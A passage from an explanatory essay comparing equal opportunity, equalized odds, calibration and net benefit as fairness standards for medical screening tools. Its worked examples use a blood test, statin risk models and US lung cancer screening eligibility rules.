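| False positive rate | 10 percent | 40 percent |

A student in section 2 whose A paper gets a B might complain that the risk of this mistake was four times as high as in section 1. Long rejects the complaint. A B from this teacher is wrong 20 percent of the time in both sections, so the student would have gained nothing by being in the other one. The argument runs as follows:

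1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, they have no complaint about it.
3. If nobody has a complaint, the inequality is not unfair.

The first premise needs more support than the example gives it. If A papers looked alike in the two sections and the teacher judged them alike, the same share would get a B in each. The shares were 10 percent in section 1 and 40 percent in section 2, so either the A papers in section 2 were closer to the borderline or the teacher was stricter there. If the papers were closer to the borderline, the student's paper would have received the same grade in section 1, and Long is right. If the teacher was stricter, the student has a reason to prefer section 1.

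The blood test raises the same problem for patients. The clinic flags anyone whose risk is above 10 percent, which means a score above 1 in group H and above 1.85 in group L. A score of 1.5 means a risk of 23 percent in group H and 5 percent in group L. At that score, a healthy person in group H gets a false alarm they would have avoided in group L, and a sick person in group L is missed but would have been found in group H. Both have a reason to prefer being in the other group, although the clinic is using its evidence correctly. Long could reply that the clinic treats equal risks equally and cannot know which of these people is sick. That reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks a patient's claim depends on their estimated risk rather than on whether they have the disease.

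Long says that similar arguments apply to false negative rates, but the grading example does not provide one. In both sections, the teacher gives a B to 80 percent of the papers that deserve it, so the example satisfies equal opportunity and violates only equalized odds.

Equalizing false positive rates can also mean giving less help to the group at higher risk, which is a serious problem for equalized odds when being flagged leads to care. Long imagines courts using risk scores to give money to people likely to be arrested again. Equal false positive rates would then require a stricter threshold for Black defendants, who would get less help than white defendants with the same risk. In the diabetes example, equalizing the rates by raising the threshold for Asian Americans would likewise mean testing fewer of them, even though diabetes is more common among them.

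Long thinks equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If 150 people were known to be equally eligible for a trip and 30 had to miss it, everyone should have the same 20 percent chance of missing it. But a clinic doesn't know who is healthy, so it cannot hold such a lottery among healthy people.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Many mistaken detentions in one community may do more damage than the same number spread across many communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detention in that community. False alarms in screening might do similar damage if they discouraged a whole community from attending.

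### Are there better ways to compare groups?

The legal scholar Hellman (2020) suggests comparing the two error rates. As Hedden describes the proposal, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate shows how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. If the ratio is much higher for one group, the decision-maker may be more willing to impose false positives on that group. Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof.

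The ratio can raise suspicion without good cause. In the blood test example, when both groups have the same risk threshold of 10 percent, the ratio is 1 in group H (16 percent divided by 16 percent) and about 0.07 in group L (3 percent divided by 44 percent). Yet the clinic gives the two mistakes the same relative weight in both groups, accepting nine false alarms for one detected case at the threshold. The ratios differ because the disease is rarer in group L. This example does not refute Hellman's more modest claim that the ratio is a reason to investigate.

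Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict if they apply to matched groups. Matching is a statistical method that pairs members of two groups who are alike in relevant respects.

In the smoking example, adjusting for heavy smoking gave both groups the same sensitivity. Matching people by smoking history also equalizes sensitivity, and it gives both groups a false positive rate of 8 percent and a PPV of 20 percent. The program then satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity.

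Matching answers the borderline-case objection, but someone has to decide which respects are relevant. If poor access to doctors means one group has more advanced disease, matching by severity would hide an injustice. Matching removes the conflict only if it accounts for the difference in prevalence. People in groups H and L with the same blood test score still have different risks, so matching by score would not give them the same PPV. Like the resampled X-rays discussed earlier, matched groups do not show how many patients in the actual population go undiagnosed.

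Pfohl, Duan and colleagues combine equalized odds with counterfactual fairness. Their definition requires that a patient would have received the same prediction as a member of another group, provided the patient's true outcome would also have been the same. This avoids comparing averages, but like other causal definitions it depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from patient records.

### Do patients and doctors want the same thing?

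Most diagnoses, unlike decisions about loans or bail, are what Paulus and Kent call non-polar, because the patient and the doctor both want an accurate answer. Paulus and Kent conclude that fairness criteria do not apply to such decisions. They argue that questions of justice arise when people have competing claims, and nobody loses when a patient gets a better prediction to help decide whether to take a statin. They therefore think the goal should be accurate and unbiased predictions for every group, and that equal error rates are unnecessary.

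Accuracy for each group is still a demanding standard, because developers must check calibration in each group, correct misleading outcome labels and collect enough data from minorities. Paulus and Kent also support including race in such models when it improves predictions. They argue that leaving race out often disadvantages minority patients most, because the predictions then mainly reflect the majority.

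The argument is strongest when a clinic can test everyone who would benefit. In the blood test example, lowering the cut-off in group L doesn't affect anyone in group H, so the clinic can judge whether the change is good for people in group L without comparing the groups.

Interests can still conflict in other ways. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that infectious diseases affect third parties, so people may disagree about the value of screening even when there are enough tests. Developers also have limited money, so collecting more data for one group may mean collecting less for another. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that it is not always obvious whether interests conflict, and that they may conflict in one use of a prediction but not in another. For example, doctors use estimates of kidney function both to choose a safe dose of a drug, where accuracy benefits the patient, and to rank patients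 for a transplant, where moving one patient up the list moves others down.

### What if follow-up tests are scarce?

When follow-up tests are scarce, patients may have to compete for them. Suppose the clinic with the blood test can give only 1,000 follow-up tests to the 20,000 people in groups H and L. It could test the people with the highest estimated risk, everyone above about 35 percent. Or it could test the people with the highest scores, regardless of group. Because the blood test works equally well in both groups, a common score cut-off satisfies equalized odds.

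| Who gets a follow-up test | Sick people found in H | Sick people found in L | Healthy people tested | Sensitivity (H, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 581 | 52 | 367 | 58, 26 percent |
| Highest score first | 492 | 99 | 409 | 49, 49 percent |

Testing by risk finds 42 more cases in total than the common cut-off, but it gives a sick person in group L less than half the chance of detection of a sick person in group H. The common cut-off finds 47 more sick people in group L and 89 fewer in group H. Each group now has a direct interest in how the clinic treats the other, so the argument that accuracy is enough no longer applies.

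Paulus and Kent agree that fairness concerns return when clinics ration care, though they do not endorse any particular criterion. The case for equal opportunity is stronger here than when tests are plentiful, because sick people are competing for something that would help them all, but scarcity does not prove that equal sensitivity is right. People who want to find as many cases as possible will prefer to test by risk, while people who think every sick person deserves the same chance will accept 42 more missed cases. In this example, the common cut-off also equalizes false positive rates with no further trade-off, but the main reason to choose it is that it gives sick people equal chances.

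### The clinician's final decision

A classifier's output often informs a later decision, such as a doctor's diagnosis or choice of treatment. Grote and Keeling argue that patients have a complaint about fairness only if that final decision is unfair. They defend what they call "affirmative algorithms", which work better for disadvantaged groups and can offset problems elsewhere in care.

Grote and Keeling's main example is a program by Pierson and colleagues that predicts knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade arthritis on X-rays with a scale developed decades ago in a white British population. The scale explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their program on patients' own reports of pain, using a diverse sample in which 20 percent were Black, and the program explained much more of the difference. Using it could make more Black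 patients eligible for surgery. Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that the program is more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, but they call this assumption speculative.

Software with unequal error rates could produce equal care. Suppose doctors find 70 percent of sick people in one group and 85 percent in another. A program then finds two thirds of the cases they missed in the first group and one third of those they missed in the second. If the doctors accept all these findings, 90 percent of sick people are found in both groups. A program that found the same share of missed cases in each group would have left more sick people undiagnosed in the first group, as a percentage, than in the second.

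The reverse can also happen. Grote and Keeling describe a criminal justice experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw the same risk scores judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in health care but think the effect is plausible there. They also cite evidence that inexperienced clinicians tend to rely too heavily on software, while experts are more likely to keep their own diagnosis.

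This argument changes where researchers should measure equal opportunity, but they still have reason to measure it. Grote and Keeling say that statistical criteria remain useful for final decisions. A hospital also should not assume that its doctors will correct a biased program, because they may have little time and the program may not show why it reached its result. If a program decides alone who gets a follow-up test, its output is the final decision for everyone it clears.

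### Leveling down

A clinic can make two groups equal by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. The leveling-down objection is that equality achieved only through harm benefits nobody, so fairness cannot require it. The earlier lottery, for example, satisfied equalized odds by missing 150 more sick people in group H, without improving anything for group L.

In Corbett-Davies and Goel's data on criminal defendants, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants under a common threshold. The researchers lowered that rate by gradually removing useful information from the predictions for Black defendants. The two rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants, the group the criterion was supposed to protect, had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

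One defense is that equality still has some value, even if not enough to justify this harm. "Algorithmic Fairness", an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones. Under the lottery, sick people in group L no longer have a comparative complaint, because sick people in group H now do equally badly. But the 150 people whose cancers or infections the clinic could have found gain a strong non-comparative complaint. In medicine, that complaint should count for more, since the clinic had the information to help them and discarded it.

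Hardt and colleagues also defend equal error rates by arguing that what developers lose by equalizing them encourages them to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate in one group is weak evidence that the data are inadequate. In their example, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, but the AUC was slightly higher for them than for white defendants (0.75). More information might therefore not close the gap in false positive rates.

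The objection applies to both definitions but is stronger against equalized odds. To satisfy equal opportunity, a clinic can usually lower the threshold for the group with more missed cases instead of worsening results for the other group, although this causes more false alarms in the first group.

A limit on false alarms can remove that option. In the example where the blood test works less well in group L, suppose the clinic allows a false positive rate of at most 16 percent in each group. To satisfy equal opportunity, it then has to raise the cut-off in group H to 1.5, which misses as many extra cases as the lottery did. But the higher cut-off is less wasteful than the lottery, because it also spares about 830 healthy people a false alarm.

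## Which definition suits a screening tool?

Equal opportunity has an advantage over equalized odds in screening because a follow-up test can correct a false alarm but not a missed case. The size of the advantage depends on what the follow-up test involves, how many people the health service can test, and how common the disease is in each group.

### Missed cases, false alarms and the second test

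With a cut-off of 1, the original blood test, which works equally well in both groups, flags 841 of the 1,000 sick people in group H and 1,428 of the 9,000 healthy ones. A confirmatory test with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent would then diagnose 799 of the flagged sick people and wrongly diagnose only 29 of the healthy ones. The 159 sick people whom the blood test missed would never reach the confirmatory test, so improving it would not help them.

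This is the main reason to prefer equal opportunity in screening. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* (Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends equalized odds when true and false positives are about equally important, and equal opportunity when equal sensitivity matters most.

The argument is weaker when the follow-up is invasive. A second blood sample is a minor burden, but a biopsy can cause bleeding or infection. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups in Lung Cancer* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) lists the harms of lung cancer screening as further tests after a false alarm, psychological harm, cancers caused by radiation, and overdiagnosis.

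Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. It causes a particular problem for equal opportunity because such a finding counts as a true positive. Suppose the blood test finds 168 of the 200 cancers in group L, the same 84 percent as in group H, but 50 of the 168 would never have caused symptoms. If the other 150 cancers are all dangerous, the test has found 118 of them, or 79 percent. If all the cancers in group H are dangerous, the test is less sensitive to dangerous cancers in group L, even though it satisfies equal opportunity.

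False alarms also make up a larger share of positive results in a group in which the disease is rare. The second test removes most false alarms, but the imbalance remains. With a cut-off of 1 in both groups, about 16 percent of the people diagnosed in group L would be healthy, compared with 3 percent in group H.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. If t is the risk above which a clinic thinks a follow-up test is worthwhile, then:

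Net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 10 percent, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a case. A net benefit of 77 per 10,000 people is as good as finding 77 cases with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

The formula also gives the best cut-off. Flagging one more person with a risk of r adds r to the expected true positives and 1 − r to the expected false positives. Net benefit changes by r − (1 − r) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only if r is greater than t. If the risk estimates are correct and the two mistakes do the same relative harm in every group, the best rule for each group is to flag everyone whose risk is above t.

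This table applies the formula to the blood test with a threshold of 10 percent. Each group has 10,000 people.

| Rule | Cut-off (H, L) | Sensitivity (H, L) | FPR (H, L) | Net benefit (H, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk threshold | 1, 1.85 | 84, 56 percent | 16, 3 percent | 683, 77 |
| Lower the cut-off in L | 1, 1 | 84, 84 percent | 16, 16 percent | 683, −4 |
| Raise the cut-off in H | 1.85, 1.85 | 56, 56 percent | 3, 3 percent | 528, 77 |
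| Meet in between | 1.28, 1.28 | 77, 77 percent | 10, 10 percent | 664, 43 |

The last three rules satisfy both definitions, because the test works equally well in the two groups. As before, lowering the cut-off in group L adds about 22 false alarms for each additional case found. That is more than twice the nine that the clinic accepts, so net benefit in group L falls from 77 to about −4. By the clinic's standard, people in group L would be slightly better off with no screening. Raising the cut-off in group H reduces net benefit even more. Of the common cut-offs, 1.28 loses the least net benefit, but it still leaves both groups worse off than the same risk threshold does.

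These results depend on the threshold t. If the follow-up is so harmless that the clinic accepts 49 false alarms for each case it finds, t is 2 percent.

| Same risk threshold for everyone | Sensitivity (H, L) | Gap | FPR (H, L) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 84, 56 percent | 28 points | 16, 3 percent | 13 points |
| 2 percent | 97, 84 percent | 13 points | 44, 16 percent | 28 points |

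The lower threshold is fairer under equal opportunity because the gap in sensitivity falls by more than half. It is no fairer under equalized odds, because the larger gap has moved from sick people to healthy people without shrinking. The equalized odds difference, which uses the larger of the two gaps, is 28 points in both rows.

At a threshold of 2 percent, lowering the cut-off in group L from 1.85 to 1 raises the group's net benefit from 106 to 137. The change increases net benefit at any threshold below about 4.3 percent and reduces it at any threshold above that. A clinic therefore has to decide how bad a false alarm is, which neither definition specifies, before it can tell whether closing a gap in sensitivity would help the group with the lower rate.

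However, net benefit does not show that the original gap is acceptable. A perfect test would have a net benefit of 1,000 in group H and 200 in group L. At the same 10 percent risk threshold, the blood test achieves 68 percent of the possible benefit in group H but 38 percent in group L. A better test could fix this difference, but moving the cut-off cannot.

### Does equalizing error rates reduce net benefit in practice?

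*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on insurance records from 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. Its models estimated the risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years, which doctors use to decide who should take a statin. Like screening, this decision about preventive treatment involves a risk score, a threshold and many people who would never have become ill.

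The researchers used the thresholds of 7.5 and 20 percent from American guidelines and adapted net benefit to statins. They assumed that a statin lowers anyone's risk by 27.5 percent of its original value, so a person with a risk of 10 percent would see it fall by 2.75 percentage points. A treatment threshold of 7.5 percent implies that the drawbacks of taking the drug are as bad as about 2.1 points of extra risk. For this person, the overall benefit would therefore be equivalent to lowering risk by about 0.7 points.

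About 13.6 percent of Black patients and 8.3 percent of Asian patients had one of the outcomes recorded within ten years. With ordinary training, Black patients had the highest sensitivity and false positive rate, and Asian patients had the lowest of both, as expected from the blood test example.

The team then added a penalty for violating equalized odds, at five strengths. As the penalty grew, the error rates of the racial groups became more similar, but every group's AUC fell, and at high strengths so did every group's net benefit, clearly. A strong penalty pushed everyone's estimate toward the average, so the model underestimated risk in the patients who most needed treatment and overestimated it in those who needed it least.

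Most of the lost net benefit came from this miscalibration. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for it, they recovered most of the loss, but the gaps in error rates returned and were at least as large as with ordinary training. A weak penalty did little or no harm, and it improved calibration because the ordinary model had somewhat overestimated risk.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in accuracy, and training for the worst-off group. After correcting for calibration, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. They conclude that fairness assessments using equalized odds "are likely to be misleading" in health care, and recommend well-calibrated models that predict accurately for every group.

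The experiment's result follows partly from the definition of net benefit, which is highest when a clinic applies the right threshold to correct risks, but the experiment also provides evidence about the size and source of the losses. It does not show how equal opportunity alone would have performed, because the penalty covered both error rates. About 82 percent of the patients either left the data before ten years had passed or started a statin, so the results rely on statistical corrections for incomplete follow-up.

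The researchers also require that the records be equally accurate for every group and that the clinic be free to choose its threshold. The study therefore does not settle what to do when doctors have missed more disease in one group, as may have happened with the chest X-ray labels, or when follow-up tests are scarce.

### When follow-up tests are scarce

The 2024 paper *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes calculating net benefit for each group before and after a model comes into use, and giving particular weight to the group with the lowest net benefit. In one case it considers, a clinic has too few tests for everyone above its preferred threshold and has to raise the threshold. The clinic can raise it less for the worst-off group.

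In the earlier example with 1,000 follow-up tests for groups H and L, the clinic would like to test everyone with a risk above 10 percent, so a false alarm still counts one ninth as much as a detected case.

| Who gets a follow-up test | Net benefit in H | Net benefit in L |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 545 | 48 |
| Highest score first | 471 | 75 |

Testing the people with the highest scores satisfies both definitions and gives group L nearly all the benefit it could get from this blood test. Group H loses 74 points and group L gains 27. A clinic could also choose a rule between the two. The proposal suggests plotting the best available compromises to show decision-makers how much total benefit they would give up for each improvement in the worst-off group.

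Net benefit can misidentify the worst-off group because it depends partly on how many sick people each group has. Group L has only 200 sick people, so its net benefit can never exceed 200. L would count as worse off than group H even if the clinic found every case in L and missed half the cases in H. The clinic could avoid this by comparing each group's net benefit with the most that group could gain, or by comparing the share of sick people found in each group, as equal opportunity does.

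### Lung cancer screening in the United States

American lung cancer screening is a useful example because the rule for choosing who gets a scan is public, and large studies have recorded who later developed cancer. The rule is a simple classifier without AI. It flags people for low-dose CT scans, which reduced lung cancer deaths by 20 percent in a large trial.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues national screening recommendations, introduced the rule in 2013. It covered people aged 55 to 80 who had at least 30 pack-years of smoking and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so smoking two packs a day for 15 years adds up to 30 pack-years.

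*Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers* (Aldrich, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2019) applied the rule to 48,364 current and former smokers in the southern United States. Of those who developed lung cancer, 255 of 791 Black smokers (32 percent) and 270 of 478 white smokers (56 percent) would have qualified for screening. The gap arose mainly because the Black smokers with cancer had a median of 25.8 pack-years, compared with 48.0 for the white smokers.

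The researchers suggested a separate threshold for Black smokers, as in the methods for adjusting a classifier after training. Requiring 20 pack-years instead of 30 for a 55-year-old current smoker would have raised sensitivity from 32 to 49 percent and the false positive rate from 17 to 28 percent, compared with 56 and 31 percent for white smokers. This would have brought the groups closer on both error rates without changing anything for white smokers.

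In 2021 the Task Force instead lowered the requirement to 20 pack-years for everyone and the minimum age to 50. Potter, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Pack-Year Smoking History*, tested the new rule on the same group of smokers after longer follow-up. They also tested an alternative that replaces 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking, regardless of how many cigarettes a person smoked per day. In the table, a false positive is someone who qualifies for scans but was not diagnosed with lung cancer during the study.

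| Rule | Sensitivity (Black, white) | FPR (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule | 32.2, 56.5 percent | 17.0, 30.6 percent |
| 2021 rule | 57.6, 74.0 percent | 36.4, 50.3 percent |
| 20 years of smoking | 85.3, 82.0 percent | 70.7, 61.5 percent |

The 2021 rule finds more cancers in both groups, and its sensitivity gap is about 16 percentage points instead of 24. The 2013 figures come from the earlier study, so part of the change may reflect the longer follow-up. Selecting people by years of smoking nearly satisfies equal opportunity. It still violates equalized odds, but now Black smokers have the higher false positive rate.

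The alternative works without information about race because it uses a better measure of risk. Black smokers with lung cancer had smoked for about as long as white smokers with lung cancer (a median of 43 and 45 years), but had smoked 12 cigarettes a day instead of 20. Pack-years give the number of cigarettes and the number of years equal weight, although earlier research linked cancer more strongly to the number of years.

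It would also mean many more scans. The published rates imply that, compared with the 2021 rule, it would cover about 370 more of the Black smokers who developed cancer and about 11,060 more who did not, or about 30 people without cancer for each additional case. For white smokers the figure is about 27. Potter and colleagues reply that many of these people have a high risk of developing cancer later. That is a fair point, but showing that the scans would do more good than harm would require an estimate of net benefit.

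The results also depend on who is in the study. Among 22,126 Black women in a second group, most of whom had smoked less, the alternative raised sensitivity from 42.5 to only 63.8 percent and the false positive rate from 13.2 to 28.3 percent.

### Did the 2021 revision reduce the disparity?

Several other studies found that the revision helped but did not close the gap. *Analysis of Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening by Race After 2021 Changes* covered 14,285 people. The share who qualified was 8.1 percentage points lower among Black participants than among white participants under the 2013 rule, and 5.7 points lower under the 2021 rule. After adjustment for age and sex, the gap narrowed less, from 7.7 to 6.2 points. *Evaluation of Revised US Preventive Services Task Force Lung Cancer Screening Guideline* predicted that Black and Hispanic smokers would remain underrepresented among those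 who qualify. CancerNetwork's *Changes to 2021 USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Broaden Eligibility* described a more favorable analysis, in which the number of lung cancer patients who would have qualified rose from 445 to 590.

Some of these figures measure demographic parity instead of equal opportunity, because they compare the share of all smokers who qualify. The difference matters if one group has a higher risk. *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reports that 21.4 percent of Black participants with a smoking history qualified under the 2021 rule, compared with 30.2 percent of white participants. Yet lung cancer was more common among the Black participants, at 2.2 percent over six years compared with 1.5 percent. For each lung cancer case in their group, 9.5 Black participants and 20.3 white participants qualified.

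The paper interprets these ratios as the number of screenings needed to detect one cancer. But the percentages show that their denominators include all cancers in each group, even those in people who did not qualify for screening, so the number of screenings per detected cancer would be higher. The ratios still show that the rule offers Black smokers less screening relative to their risk.

### Equal sensitivity or equal treatment of equal risk?

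The two main ideas of fairness lead to the same conclusion for Black and white smokers but conflict for Hispanic and Asian American smokers. Equal opportunity requires screening to cover a larger share of cancers in Black smokers, and treating people with equal risk equally also means offering more Black smokers a scan.

Young and colleagues showed this with a model that estimates how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly scans. They applied it to a survey of 6,915 current and former smokers aged 50 to 80, who represented 44 million Americans. They measured how much of the life that screening could save in each group would actually be saved, rather than the share of cancers found. The advantage of this measure, which they call "program sensitivity", is that it gives little weight to cancers that screening could not help.

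One study compared a single threshold of 16.2 days, which the American College of Chest Physicians recommends, with separate thresholds that would save 65 percent of the life that could be saved in each group.

| Group | Life saved with a threshold of 16.2 days | Threshold needed to save 65 percent | People screened per 10 years of life gained (single, separate thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic American | 26 percent | 6.5 days | 164, 285 |
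| Asian American | 35 percent | 7.3 days | 158, 259 |
| White | 54 percent | 12.6 days | 127, 148 |
| African American | 60 percent | 13.8 days | 128, 138 |

Separate thresholds would qualify a Hispanic smoker who stands to gain 7 days of life but exclude a Black smoker who stands to gain 13. The program would have to screen about twice as many Hispanic as Black smokers to gain the same amount of life, exposing more people to the harms of screening. Young and colleagues conclude that no rule can achieve both kinds of equality when the distribution of benefit differs between groups, and that guideline committees should state which kind they have chosen.

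This is strong evidence that the conflict matters in practice. The exact numbers are less certain, because the model is less well calibrated for Asian Americans than for white Americans and the calculation assumes that everyone who qualifies attends.

Newer evidence supports choosing people for screening by estimated risk, provided developers correct errors in the estimates. *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gotkine and Madeiros, 2026) reports that risk-based strategies were more efficient than the Task Force's rule and varied less across racial and ethnic groups. But *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) describes a study of 16 risk models in which sensitivity differed between groups and every model underestimated risk in Black participants. A common risk threshold would then unintentionally hold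 Black smokers to a stricter standard.

Leaving race out of a model can have a similar effect. *Designing equitable algorithms* estimates that a diabetes model without race would deny screening to nearly 14 percent of Asian patients although they could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9 percent of white patients who could expect to be worse off. Better information about individuals could reduce the need to include race. *Advocates fight for expanded lung cancer screening guidelines* (Noguchi, 2026) reports that health advocates want the lung screening rules to consider family history and exposure to radon, a radioactive gas.

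Qualifying for a scan also doesn't mean getting one. *Years After He Quit Smoking, a Lung Cancer Scan Saved His Life* (Span, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of eligible Americans are up to date with screening. *Racial inequalities in eligibility and access to lung cancer screening*, a review of American studies, describes Black people as the least likely to get screened despite their greater need. Suppose a rule covers 80 percent of cancers in each of two groups, but 30 percent of eligible people attend in one group and 20 percent in the other. If attendance does not depend on who has cancer, screening reaches 24 percent of cancers in the first group and 16 percent in the second, so the program fails equal opportunity even though the rule satisfies it.

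### A minimum sensitivity for every group

A health service can also require a tool to reach a minimum sensitivity in every group, without requiring sensitivity to be equal across groups. A developer cannot meet this requirement by lowering sensitivity in the group where it is higher, and small remaining gaps between groups do not count as a failure.

In the version of the blood test that works less well in group L, sensitivity in that group is only 69 percent at a cut-off of 1. Reaching a minimum of 80 percent would require lowering the group's cut-off to 0.66, which would find about 22 more cases and add about 950 false alarms. Raising sensitivity further, to the 84 percent of group H, would find 8 more cases and add another 520 false alarms.

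Regulators already use minimum sensitivities and specificities for whole populations. IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor. In the trial that led to its American authorization in 2018, it had to exceed a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 82.5 percent, and it reached 87.2 and 90.7 percent. Those minimums applied to all participants together, so low sensitivity in a small group would not necessarily have made the program fail.

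Applying a minimum sensitivity to every group requires enough sick people in each. With 100 sick people, measured sensitivity would have to be about 87 percent for researchers to be reasonably confident that true sensitivity was above 80 percent. Choosing the minimum is also a value judgment, and a poor choice can do harm. In the original blood test example, with a risk threshold of 10 percent, a minimum sensitivity of 80 percent would reduce net benefit in group L from 77 to about 26.

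### Do laws and guidelines name either definition?

The main laws do not require either definition. Grazioso and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take appropriate measures, but does not specify how to measure bias. These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most AI that is itself a medical device falls under a different part of the Act, so the date may differ for diagnostic software.

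EU discrimination law is more relevant to unequal error rates. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Grazioso and colleagues note that a statistical gap does not prove discrimination, but can shift the burden of proof to the organization responsible. A hospital might then have to explain why its tool misses more disease in one group. Evidence that closing the gap would do more harm than good would be relevant.

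Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test for indirect discrimination. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 required health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. None of these laws requires equal opportunity or equalized odds by name.

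Guidelines for researchers are more specific about what to report. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance in important subgroups and explain any steps they took to improve fairness, but they can choose which definition of fairness to use. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe equalized odds as a practical way to identify disparities. They also recommend reporting calibration and net benefit, and matching the evaluation to the tool's purpose. Their framework is a proposal and has no official status.

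The Task Force's lung screening recommendation comes closest to using equal opportunity. As Young and colleagues point out, it discusses differences in the share of people with lung cancer who would have qualified for screening. This share is the sensitivity, but the recommendation does not require it to be equal.

### Matching the definition to the tool

A health service should check the quality of its records before applying any of these standards. Carbunaru and colleagues advise against equalized odds and equal opportunity when the recorded outcome may be biased. Biased records also distort calibration and net benefit, so switching to those measures would not solve the problem.

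A fairness score needs to be reported with the error rates, because the score can improve while an error rate gets worse. Researchers trained a model to predict five-year survival after bladder cancer surgery and measured its equalized odds ratio, which is 1 when all groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. Adjusting the thresholds for each group improved the ratio from 0.619 to 0.750, but raised the overall false positive rate from 83.0 to 88.9 percent.

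The table gives the most suitable main standard for each kind of tool, assuming reliable records. Whichever standard it chooses, a health service should report sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration for every group.

| Type of tool | Main standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First screening test with a safe, readily available second test | Equal opportunity, achieved by raising the lower sensitivity | A missed patient gets no second test, while a false alarm does little harm. |
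| Software that clears patients without a doctor's review | Minimum sensitivity for every group | Nobody checks the cases it misses, and making another group's results worse cannot satisfy the standard. |
| Screening with invasive follow-up or frequent overdiagnosis | Calibration with net benefit in each group | Equalizing sensitivity can do more harm than good where the disease is rare. |
| Risk score for preventive treatment, such as statins | Calibration with net benefit in each group | The patient and doctor need an accurate risk to weigh the treatment's benefits and drawbacks. |
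| Triage for scarce follow-up tests | Equal opportunity, with net benefit reported for each group | Sick patients compete for the same tests, and the health service should know how many cases equality would cost. |
| Confirmatory test that leads directly to treatment | Equalized odds as a check, with the cause of any gap investigated | No later test corrects either mistake, so both missed disease and needless treatment can do serious harm. |
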